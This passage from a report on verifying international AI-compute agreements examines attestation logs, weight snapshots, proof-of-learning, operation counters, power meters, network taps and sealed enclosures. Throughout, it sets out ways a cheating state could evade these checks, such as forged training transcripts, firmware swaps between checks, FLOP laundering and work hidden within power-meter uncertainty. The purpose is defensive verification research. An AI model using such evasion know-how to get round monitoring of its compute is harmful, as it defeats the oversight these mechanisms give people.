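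The deposit also protects the end of the log. If the owner removed entries 3 and 4 together, the first two would still form an intact chain, and only the deposited hash, or a rule requiring four entries a day, would reveal the loss. Until the next deposit, an owner with the key can rewrite the latest entries. The chain also doesn't check whether entries are true, so if corrupted firmware reports itself as approved, the log will preserve that false report.

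The times in the table also need evidence, because the owner may control the clock. If entry 3 contains a random number that the Verifier sent at noon, the chip cannot have signed the entry before noon. If the Verifier receives the entry's hash at 12:10, the chip must have signed it by then.

### A log for 100,000 chips

At four entries a day each, the invented state's 100,000 chips would produce 400,000 entries daily. It would be awkward to deposit a separate hash for each chip and to go through whole chains whenever a question came up. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The computer hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. The owner deposits only the root.

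To prove later that an entry was in the log that day, the owner shows the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 400,000 entries this takes 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes at the common 32 bytes each. The Verifier recalculates the root and compares it with the deposit. It does not see the other entries, which should make the method easier for a secretive state to accept.

A transparency log is a public Merkle tree that its operator can only add to. The operator publishes the root regularly and can prove that each new version contains everything in the old one. The web has relied for years on a system of such logs called Certificate Transparency. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites record them in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. Anyone can check the logs for certificates that should not have been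 issued.

For AI chips, every party to an agreement could receive the same root each day. As long as the secretariat and a rival state compared roots, a Prover could not show them different histories. Sharing roots would also protect the Prover, because the Verifier could not later alter the record to fabricate a violation.

States are unlikely to publish the entries themselves, but they could publish the hashes. They would first add a secret random value to each entry so that outsiders could not identify it by hashing likely contents and comparing the results. Outsiders could still estimate roughly how many chips were reporting from the number of hashes, unless the owner added dummy entries.

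### What a routine entry would contain

Much of the content for an oversight log exists already. Intel offers a service that checks up to eight Nvidia GPUs per request, and its documentation includes a sample result for two Blackwell chips (Intel, 2026). Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines many of the fields. The table compares the sample's results for each chip with what an oversight log would probably need. The selection of items is illustrative and not a published standard.

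| Field | Purpose | In Intel's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and unique identity | Match the chip to the Register | Yes |
| Driver and firmware versions, result of the comparison | Show that approved firmware ran | Yes |
| Secure boot and debugging status | Show that the protections were on | Yes |
| Verifier's random number | Rule out an old answer | Yes |
| Certificate status | Show that the credentials were valid | Yes |
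| Sequence number and time | Reveal missing entries | No |
| Number of restarts | Reveal restarts between entries | No |
| Hash of the previous entry | Reveal edits and deletions | No |
| Site code from the Register | Compare with location checks | No |

The missing fields are simple, but the chip would have to sign them along with the rest, because a sequence number that the owner's server adds afterwards would prove little. The restart counter also has to survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to reset it.

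Daily reports from each chip seem frequent enough to expose a forbidden run early. At the speed assumed earlier, the invented state's chips could together do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, or 3.5 percent of the 10^26 threshold, and 24 percent in a week. If chips reported monthly, the 29-day forbidden run described earlier could start and finish between two reports.

If checks came at the same time every day, an owner able to load other firmware could do so after each check and switch back before the next. Random check times make this riskier for the owner. The restart counter also helps if switching firmware requires a restart.

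Frequent checks would not overload computers. Checking 100,000 chips four times a day, in groups of eight, would take 50,000 requests a day, or fewer than one a second. If each chip's entry takes 3 kilobytes, roughly the length of one chip's results in Intel's sample, a year of entries would take about 440 gigabytes and fit on a laptop.

Because storage is cheap, the parties could keep the log for many years, which would help if a whistleblower came forward long after a violation. The owner could hold the full entries while the Verifier kept only the daily roots, which take up less than 12 kilobytes a year. However, checking an old signature requires the certificates behind it, which may have expired. In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the approved values expire in October and December 2027, so anyone checking such an entry in 2032 would need copies of them and proof that they were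 valid when the entry was made.

### Isolated sites and silent chips

Some data centres, especially military ones, have no connection to the outside world. Shavit suggests that chips in these data centres store the hashes of their activity records in permanent memory that only their firmware can write to, until an inspector reads them. A connected chip could instead sign each hash, send it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Either method could also store attestation entries.

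Making a chip wait for an acknowledgement limits how long it can work unobserved, but a fault at the Verifier's end could then stop a lawful training run on thousands of chips. Intel's service, for example, normally forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's and returns an error instead of a result if Nvidia's is down. A long delay can also make the random number expire. Operators can run the check locally, but they still depend on Nvidia for approved values and certificate status. An isolated site would need someone to carry in fresh copies of both.

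Storing entries on the chip makes an ordinary network failure easy to recognise. The chip keeps writing entries during the failure and delivers them later, with no gap in the entry numbers or hashes. This works only if the chip can collect the Verifier's random numbers locally, for example from a sealed device on the site. Otherwise, the entries show the order in which the chip made them but don't convincingly show when.

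A chip produces no entries if it is switched off or if its owner has found a way to run other firmware, and the two cases look the same from outside at the time. The restart counter may help afterwards, because a chip that stayed off needs one restart to come back, while a chip that ran other firmware needs at least two. But an owner who can defeat secure boot may also be able to defeat the counter. The log can therefore show how long a chip produced no entries, but often not why, and the agreement has to specify what happens when an entry is missing.

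### Why the aim is evidence of tampering

All of this assumes that the fused key stays secret and that secure boot works. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both, and the owner of a registered chip has that access.

Shavit's answer to tampering is to make sure that inspectors detect it. Most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, particularly if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging. Ansari takes a similar view and compares this standard to the IAEA's, which is meant to make a cheating state leave evidence.

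This standard is much more realistic than a tamper-proof chip, partly because attacks on individual chips are slow. Every chip has its own key, so a key extracted from one chip does not work for another. A laboratory that extracted one key a day would need almost 14 years to extract the keys from all 5,000 chips at one site of the invented state. Ansari considers physical attacks on thousands of chips economically implausible even for highly capable actors.

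The argument has two gaps. Some attacks infer a key from outside signals such as power use and may leave no visible damage. Others exploit a design flaw shared by every chip of the same type, so a single discovery could compromise all of them. Ansari's greatest worry about states is a related problem, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that ends up in an entire production run. A search for scratches and broken seals would miss it.

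The record suggests that shared flaws are common. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module in 2020, even though the module had a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. But iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s, so sustained effort can improve security.

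Outsiders also have trouble checking Nvidia's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a scan of about 4.2 million positions in an H100's control registers. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. No public documentation explains what each of these does or whether it needs to be readable. A rival state would probably want an explanation before relying on the chip's signature, even though the finding doesn't prove there is a weakness.

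Chipmakers can repair some flaws by updating the firmware, but they cannot change the permanent start-up code in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A Verifier that found a serious flaw in the root of trust would therefore probably have to tolerate the flaw for years and rely more on evidence from outside the chip.

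## Records of what the chips computed

Attestation can make a chip's records believable, but someone still has to decide what the chip should record. A complete record is not feasible. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device copying all the data that one chip or server exchanges with others would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Shavit's 2023 design instead saves occasional samples of the model, and the Prover later has to explain how each one was produced.

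### Snapshots of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many of them for one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards of millions or billions of numbers, one per chip. In every training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate the gradient (the direction in which to change each weight so that the model does slightly better) and update the weights. Each chip's shard is therefore the result of everything the run has done so far.

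Shavit's design records it in four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to its host server, and the Prover keeps the copy in its own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard and saves it where the Prover cannot change it.
4. Later, the Verifier picks a hash and asks the Prover for the shard that produced it. No other shard will match.

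Snapshots have to be taken at random moments, as attestation checks do, because a Prover who knew the schedule could load a harmless model's weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, because the chips in a training run work in step, and when one freezes, all the others may have to wait. Shavit's sample calculation uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the forbidden 29-day run on the invented state's 100,000 chips would leave about 290,000 snapshots, and only about 5.5 percent of the chips would have none.

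Many of those snapshots would come from early in the run, when the model was still below the threshold. They would not prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the Verifier's threshold, which is another reason to set that threshold at half the official figure.

The firmware also has to know where in memory the weights are. Otherwise, a Prover could keep harmless weights in the part that the firmware copies and train a different model in the rest. The location differs from program to program, so Shavit suggests logging the program along with the weights, so that the Verifier can work out later where the weights were. A stricter option is for chips to run only programs that a server trusted by the Verifier has checked and signed.

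### The training transcript

A single shard is a list of numbers that is meaningless on its own, and it doesn't show how many other shards the model had. To explain the shard, the Prover keeps a training transcript with three parts: the run's settings, including the seed for its random numbers; the training data, in the order it was used; and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.

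Training with the same settings and data produces almost the same weights every time, and a match by chance is practically impossible. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. A Prover who has to present a convincing transcript for every logged shard must therefore reveal the real run or forge a training history for each shard.

Besides the FLOP total, a genuine transcript shows the Verifier what data the developer used and how much of the run was reinforcement learning. The Verifier can also test the finished model. If an agreement limited machine-generated training data, inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the logged data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests.

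The Prover has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a shard alone does not show whether it came from a small or large run. This takes a lot of storage, since a single checkpoint may fill terabytes.

A Prover might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Taken literally, this would forbid fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a finished model. A workable rule would have to let the Prover attach the earlier model's transcript. If the earlier model is a free download from a foreign company, the Prover won't have that transcript, and the Verifier could only confirm that the starting weights match the published file.

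### Re-running part of a run

The Verifier could check a transcript by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much compute as the original. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier would need 100,000 H100s of its own for 29 days. The Prover would also be unwilling to hand over its data and weights, so most proposals do any re-running on machines that both sides trust.

Proof-of-learning is a cheaper check. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and Shavit adapts it to oversight. It works like this:

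1. The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random.
2. It picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, which are k training steps apart.
3. It loads W_i, repeats the k steps with the data in the transcript, and gets its own result, W′_{i+k}.
4. It accepts the segment if the two results are close enough:

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. If a fifth of the segments were false, 20 random checks would miss all of them only about 1 percent of the time. Re-running 1 percent of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s, but an international body could plausibly afford that.

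### Small numerical differences

The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs rarely agree exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers, which are 32 apart near 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0. Different GPUs and software add in different orders, and over thousands of steps the resulting differences between the two models grow.

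The drift limits how far apart the checkpoints can be, because longer segments require the Verifier to allow a larger ε, which lets a dishonest Prover deviate further without being detected. Shorter segments keep ε small but require more checkpoints. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, which Baker and colleagues cite, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

The Prover can reduce the problem by switching off the hardware features that cause the variation, but this often slows the work considerably. It can instead round intermediate results and store every rounding decision, which takes a lot of space. Alternatively, the Verifier can ignore small differences, but nobody has shown that this is safe against someone who hides changes inside the tolerance.

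Badash and colleagues instead worked out exactly how three generations of Nvidia GPUs, including the H100's, round and add. Their software repeats the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and its results matched to the last bit in every test, with matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The Verifier only needs to know which GPU did the original work. The GPU is unchanged, so it runs at full speed. To reproduce training exactly, the Verifier would also have to reproduce its other operations and the order in which the software ran them. Ordinary processors are also much slower than GPUs, so this method suits spot checks of single calculations better than whole segments.

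### False transcripts

Later researchers found ways to produce false records that pass the original proof-of-learning check. A state cheating under oversight has the real training transcript and can edit it, which makes forgery easier than it is for someone who falsely claims to have trained a model and has never seen the transcript. The state might also use more computation on the forgery than it used on the training.

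Partial re-running can establish that a transcript leads to the claimed weights, but not that the Prover actually produced them that way. Baker and colleagues collect additional tests to check this, many of them from Choi and colleagues. The table pairs some of these tests with the forgeries they are meant to stop.

| Forgery | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Joining parts of different runs into one transcript | Test every segment for sudden jumps in the weights |
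| Choosing starting weights or a data order that leads to a planned result | Require random starting weights and a random data order that the Verifier can check |
| Listing data that the model never saw | Test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it supposedly just saw |
| Writing "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data | Require the code to have the structure of real training |

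Random checks are not enough to catch joined runs. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and only one contains the false join, checking 20 at random will find it 2 percent of the time. A test that needs little compute can be run on all 1,000 segments, which gives a much better chance of finding it.

These defences are rules of thumb, and nobody has proved that they stop every forgery. According to Shavit, the Verifier has one advantage because the Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will use. The Verifier could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its detection methods. The compute balance would also help, because a state that has to account for its chips' time has less of it left for forging.

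Cryptography could in principle replace these tests with a mathematical proof that every step was correct. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider such proofs too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger.

Their own system is a working prototype of a less demanding kind. At every training step, it records hashes of the data and a short mathematical summary of the weights, and adds them to a signed hash chain. It then replays about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. The summary is designed so that changing the weights without changing the summary requires altering a great many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch in a replay. If each false step has an independent 1 percent chance of being replayed, the chance that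 none is replayed is 37 percent for 100 false steps and less than 1 percent for 500.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. It detected data that the trainer had secretly added, which the memory test of Choi and colleagues does not do reliably. On two H100s, it made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory. Shavit had warned that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, so the system's overhead is probably still too high for routine use.

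The prototype also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate. They built the prototype for scientists submitting results to a leaderboard, and the assumption may be reasonable there, but it is a poor one to make about a state. Attested firmware would be a safer place for such a program. Even then, the certificate would cover only the runs that the trainer chose to certify, so the Verifier would still need something like Shavit's snapshots to learn of the others.

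### Workload certificates

With snapshots, most of the checking happens after the run. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative called hardware-backed workload certificates, in which trusted software on the cluster checks each job as it runs. This method relies on secure boot to ensure that the software is present.

1. When the Prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where the weights and data will be.
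2. The trusted software examines the code and the data moving through the cluster to see whether the declaration is true.
3. It checks the properties that the agreement requires, such as the result of a safety test.
4. It signs a certificate with the findings, or with a data log that the Verifier can test later.

The Verifier could learn what kind of job ran and whether it met the rules without seeing the code or the weights. The chips could keep a count of certificates to stop the Prover from hiding any. If the count at a site is 212 and the Prover presents 209, the certificates for three jobs are missing.

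Step 2 is the weak point because the software must determine what the code does even if the programmer tried to obscure it, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The software cannot treat whatever leaves the cluster at the end as the trained model, because a Prover could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary output. A Prover could also connect some chips that lack the trusted software and run the unrecorded part of the work on them. To guard against this, each chip could require a signed certificate from its neighbours before exchanging data with them.

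### Counting operations

A chip could also count its operations. H100s already have counters for FLOP and data traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging software. Anyone who controls the firmware can tamper with them, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

A stronger design would put the counter in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can observe all the instructions and data that pass between them. A sealed enclosure around both chips would erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it.

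Simply adding up the counts from many chips can count the same work more than once. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each does 5 more units and passes its result to chip D, which does 1 more. The total behind D's result is 21 units. But if B and C each report a running total of 15, D's total will be 31, because it includes A's work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) avoids this by having each chip keep a list of all the chips that contributed, with a separate count for each. A list of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

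The Prover could also save a half-trained model, remove it from the cluster and load it again as if it were ordinary data, so that the count restarted from zero. The same paper calls this FLOP "laundering" and suggests that the list include the hash and size of all data loaded from outside the cluster. The Verifier could then ask what a suspiciously large file was.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that the chips enforce a FLOP limit, though it acknowledges that developers might evade it by splitting up the task.

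Even a perfect counter would record only how much the chips computed. A month of weather simulation and a month of forbidden training can produce the same total, so a counter is useful mainly as a check on other records. If the transcripts account for 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the counters record 9 × 10^25, the Prover must still explain a third of the computation.

### Inference and non-AI work

Much of the work AI chips do may be legal. Besides training AI models, they run climate models and other simulations, and they do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. An agreement that limits training needs records that distinguish training from these other uses.

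Inference is easier to check than training, where the weights change at every step. A model in everyday use keeps the same weights, so repeated snapshots of one chip should give the same hash for as long as the chip serves that model. Shavit notes that the Verifier could check inference snapshots much as it would check training snapshots. Baker and colleagues would also re-run a random sample of users' requests, and they think the random variation between runs can be controlled with little overhead for inference.

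Simulations have no weights to record. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish simulations from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way. That exemption would be a serious loophole. If the invented state could exempt a fifth of its chips for weather research, those 20,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

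Baker and colleagues would treat many simulations like training runs. The Prover would save the simulation's state at intervals, and the Verifier would re-run the work between two neighbouring saves. For a program that examines many separate items, such as possible drugs, the Verifier could re-run it on a random selection of them. This seems better than an exemption, though every research group with an unusual program would have to make its work repeatable.

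Software can also guess a job's type from measurements such as how busy the chip's cores are. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. Even with honest owners, 95 percent accuracy would mean 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs.

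Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips that the owner has declared for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests putting chips in groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Text takes up little space, so a connection of 10 megabytes a second would be enough to serve many users. But the gradients for a model with a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, and sending them once over the same connection would take more than two days.

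*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows limits of this kind and limits on the chips' speed. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off.

Better training methods are weakening the bandwidth limit. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. The many separate sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights in this way. That is far below the frontier, but the limit may not remain effective for the life of a treaty.

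### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to a set of problems, which is inference. A program scores the answers, and a training step updates the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next answers.

Reinforcement learning undermines two of the defences against forgery, because most of its training data does not exist before the run starts. The Prover cannot commit to the full dataset in advance by having the chip log a hash of it, as Shavit proposes, and the Verifier cannot require a random order for the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the model generated the data. The transcript could contain the problems, answers, scores and random seeds, and the Verifier could re-run a sample of the generation as well as a sample of the updates.

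The agreement also has to define which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose the invented state spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on ordinary training, 5 × 10^25 on generating answers and 2 × 10^25 on training on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If only the training steps count, the total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the run needs no approval.

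If generation does count, the state has a reason to report it as customer service. Snapshots could help expose this, because a chip that generates answers for training has to load new weights whenever the model improves, whereas a chip that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks. The slow connections would also hinder generation for training, since loading a terabyte of new weights at 10 megabytes a second takes more than a day. But a developer could send only a small set of changes, or update the generating chips less often. Ansari expects that training and inference may eventually become too similar for rules to rely on the distinction.

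### How long it would take

In April 2026, Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI compute, and rated how ready each was. Physical inspections, export controls and cloud providers' billing records are available now. Location checks in software and chip registries are nearly ready. On-chip FLOP metering, proof-of-training (Ansari's term for checks on transcripts) and off-switches built into chips still need research and development, and are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most.

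Ansari estimates that the new features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take about 4 more years until enough chips have them. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would have the features some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, other countries may also make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get the features into every new chip.

Ansari takes these figures from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues. Ansari's detailed discussion cites them for on-chip metering, assuming that leading chip firms do the work. The introduction also applies them to proof-of-training, which is questionable. Proof-of-training requires a transcript check that a state cannot fool, and nobody can schedule that discovery the way a chip company can schedule the design of a counter.

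The ratings reflect the literature published up to early 2026, and Ansari took the more pessimistic view wherever sources disagreed. The research and development category is meant for ideas without working prototypes. Liu and Sharma's system appeared five months later, so that description is already out of date for small models and a fairly honest trainer.

Deployment might also take less than four years if owners could add the hardware to chips they already have. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the guarantee processor could be ready in less than two years, including testing, and then retrofitted to existing chips.

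## Checking the log against outside measurements

Attestations, weight snapshots and operation counts all come from chips that the Prover owns, so one successful attack on the firmware could make them all false and still consistent with each other. The Verifier therefore needs measurements that do not pass through those chips. If the log shows an H100 idle all night while a power meter shows it drawing its maximum of 700 watts, one of the two is wrong, and a state that wants to hide the difference has to falsify both so that they match.

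Outside instruments also work with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues point out that instrument makers can design for security from the start, which chip companies rarely do. But these instruments provide only indirect evidence of what a chip did, so they are less precise and could miss a small share of undeclared work.

### Power meters

Every operation takes energy, so a site's electricity use limits how much its chips can have computed. Data centres already meter their electricity, and the Verifier could add its own meters to the units that distribute power to the servers. A site of 5,000 H100s would need 625 meters, one for each server of eight chips.

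Measuring each chip's electricity use separately would be more precise but may require a redesigned server. A few standard meters could instead cover the whole building, but the Verifier would then have to subtract the electricity that cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment use, and every subtraction adds error.

A meter misses any power that bypasses it. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat.

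### Network taps

If a network tap copies enough of the data passing through a cable, the Verifier can test whether the declared job accounts for the traffic. A tap between chips could record the gradients of a training run, but the hardware for these links is proprietary and sometimes shares a package with the chip, so its maker would have to redesign it to add a tap. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less.

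Encryption is another obstacle. A tap on an encrypted link, such as one between Blackwell chips, is of little use unless the owner shares the key, and sharing it may weaken the owner's security.

### Cameras, seals and satellites

Cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened a server, removed a chip or disconnected a meter. They provide no information about computation, but the other instruments depend on them. Data centres already have security cameras, but the Verifier would need ones whose recordings the owner cannot edit unnoticed. The IAEA has long used such cameras in nuclear plants.

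Satellites can photograph buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show heat, but neither can distinguish a training run from a weather simulation. They are more useful for finding hidden sites than for checking a declared site's log. The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | What it measures | Main source of error | Fit with existing data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Electricity use over time | Energy per operation varies | Good for servers and buildings, harder for single chips |
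| Network tap | Data entering or leaving a group of chips | Encryption, untapped links | Good at the edge of a cluster, poor between chips |
| Cameras and seals | Access to equipment and movement of chips | Blind spots, skilled tampering | Good |
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Small or disguised sites, other sources of heat | Nothing to install |

### Sealed enclosures

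The sealed guarantee processor from the previous section is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would put monitoring as close to the chip as possible. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips may exchange data with it. In one version, the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

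This would give the Verifier much of the visibility that on-chip firmware would provide, without relying on the chipmaker. According to Ansari, the designers recommend open-source security designs for the processor, which both parties could examine. But if someone defeats the single processor or its enclosure, that chip loses its protection. All the chip's data also has to pass through the processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

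Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which one enclosure surrounds a whole server. The invented site would then need 625 enclosures instead of 5,000. Repairs would be awkward, because replacing a faulty fan inside the enclosure would set off the protection unless the parties had agreed on a way to open it.

Funding for FlexHEG research has been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s, and mention another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

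### Cankaya's retrofit design

Another approach leaves the AI chips untouched and monitors the cables around them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, combines taps with the re-running of sampled jobs:

1. The parties put a group of chips inside a closed perimeter, so that data can enter or leave only through monitored cables. For inference, a few hundred chips per group may be enough.
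2. A tap on each cable hashes the passing traffic. It does not interpret the content, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, which gives both parties the same signal. The Prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The Prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
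5. Later, the Verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The Prover loads the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
6. At least three independent systems there check the data and re-run the job. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

If the Prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the job's results cannot be reproduced, or the three systems disagree, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a fault.

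Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records is false and the Verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the Verifier checks 300 records and finds none false, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of all the records are false. That limit hardly depends on the number of chips. With 3,000 checks and no false record, it falls to 0.1 percent.

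The main advantage is that the two sides never have to trust the same digital chip. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Both sides do have to trust a few optical parts, such as the splitters, but these contain no software and are much easier to inspect.

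Taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. Nobody has built the whole system, but Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. At $30,000 per H100, those limits would be $15 million and $1.5 million for the invented site.

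Training is harder to cover than inference. The perimeter might have to enclose every chip in a run; otherwise, the taps would have to handle the extremely fast links between groups of chips. A Prover could also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would counter this with filters and jamming, and thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. The design also needs continuous physical monitoring, possibly including guards.

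Cankaya expects that totals, such as a model's training FLOP, will not be enough to catch covert development. That is a good argument for rules on which models may run and what people may use them for. But if an agreement limits FLOP, the Verifier still has to check the total.

### The compute balance

To calculate the compute balance, the Verifier subtracts the declared computation from its own estimate:

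B = C_estimated − C_declared

The table applies this to one site of 5,000 H100s over a month. All the figures are illustrative, including the error.

| | Share of peak | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Most the chips could do | 100% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Estimated from power | 55% | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Declared | 35% | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 20% | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Assumed error of the estimate | 10% | 1.3 × 10^24 |

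The gap is twice the error. Whether it counts as an anomaly depends on the alarm threshold the parties have set. If the gap continued for a year, the unexplained computation would reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. One site would stay below the limit of 10^26 FLOP, but four sites with the same gap would together reach about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run.

If the error varies at random from month to month, most of it cancels out over the year, and the yearly total is off by only about 3 percent of peak. If the Verifier has misjudged the chips' energy efficiency, the same error recurs every month and the yearly error stays at 10 percent.

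Part of the gap could also come from how the two sides count. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. The chips then do more operations than the job needs, and a meter measures the energy used for all of them. The forward pass, in which the model processes its data, is about a third of the work in a typical training step. Suppose the Prover ran every forward pass twice but counted it only once. Its chips would have worked at about 47 percent of peak on declared jobs, and the gap would shrink to 8 percent, which is less than the error. The Declaration therefore has to state which operations it counts.

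Baker and colleagues also describe a balance in chip-hours, in which the Verifier compares the hours the chips were active, as recorded by the meters, with the hours the declared jobs would have needed if they ran efficiently. Suppose all 5,000 chips were active for the whole month. At an efficiency of 50 percent, which good training runs commonly reach, the declared work would need only 70 percent of those hours, leaving 30 percent unexplained. But an honest owner with poorly written software might run the same work at 35 percent efficiency and need all the hours.

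The Verifier could avoid accusing owners whose software is slow by offering to help them make it faster. Baker and colleagues suggest offering this help, and even compensation, though some states would object to giving a rival technical assistance.

### What a power reading leaves open

An error of 10 percent is too optimistic if the Verifier has only power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such readings fail to rule out, using measurements on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They start from a simple model of a chip's power use:

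P = r × F + P_0

Here P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P_0 is everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The value of r depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. A few operations with high r can use as much energy as many with low r.

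Suppose a Prover declares 100 operations, and honest work costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation. The Verifier has to accept a reading of up to 120 units. A cheating Prover does the declared work for 80 units and has 40 left. If hidden operations cost 0.5 units each, it can do 80 of them without arousing suspicion. In general, the energy limit on hidden work is

C_hidden ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE_0) / r_hidden

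ΔE_0 is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything other than computation. The hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because capacity refers to the declared number format, and an A100 does 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This bound assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues also report a work schedule that uses the same energy as honest use and hides work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity.

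If that figure held for the invented state's H100s, hidden work could run at 41 percent of capacity even with a balance of zero. Across all 20 sites, that work would exceed 10^26 FLOP within a month. The calculation already assumes a perfect meter, so a better one would not help.

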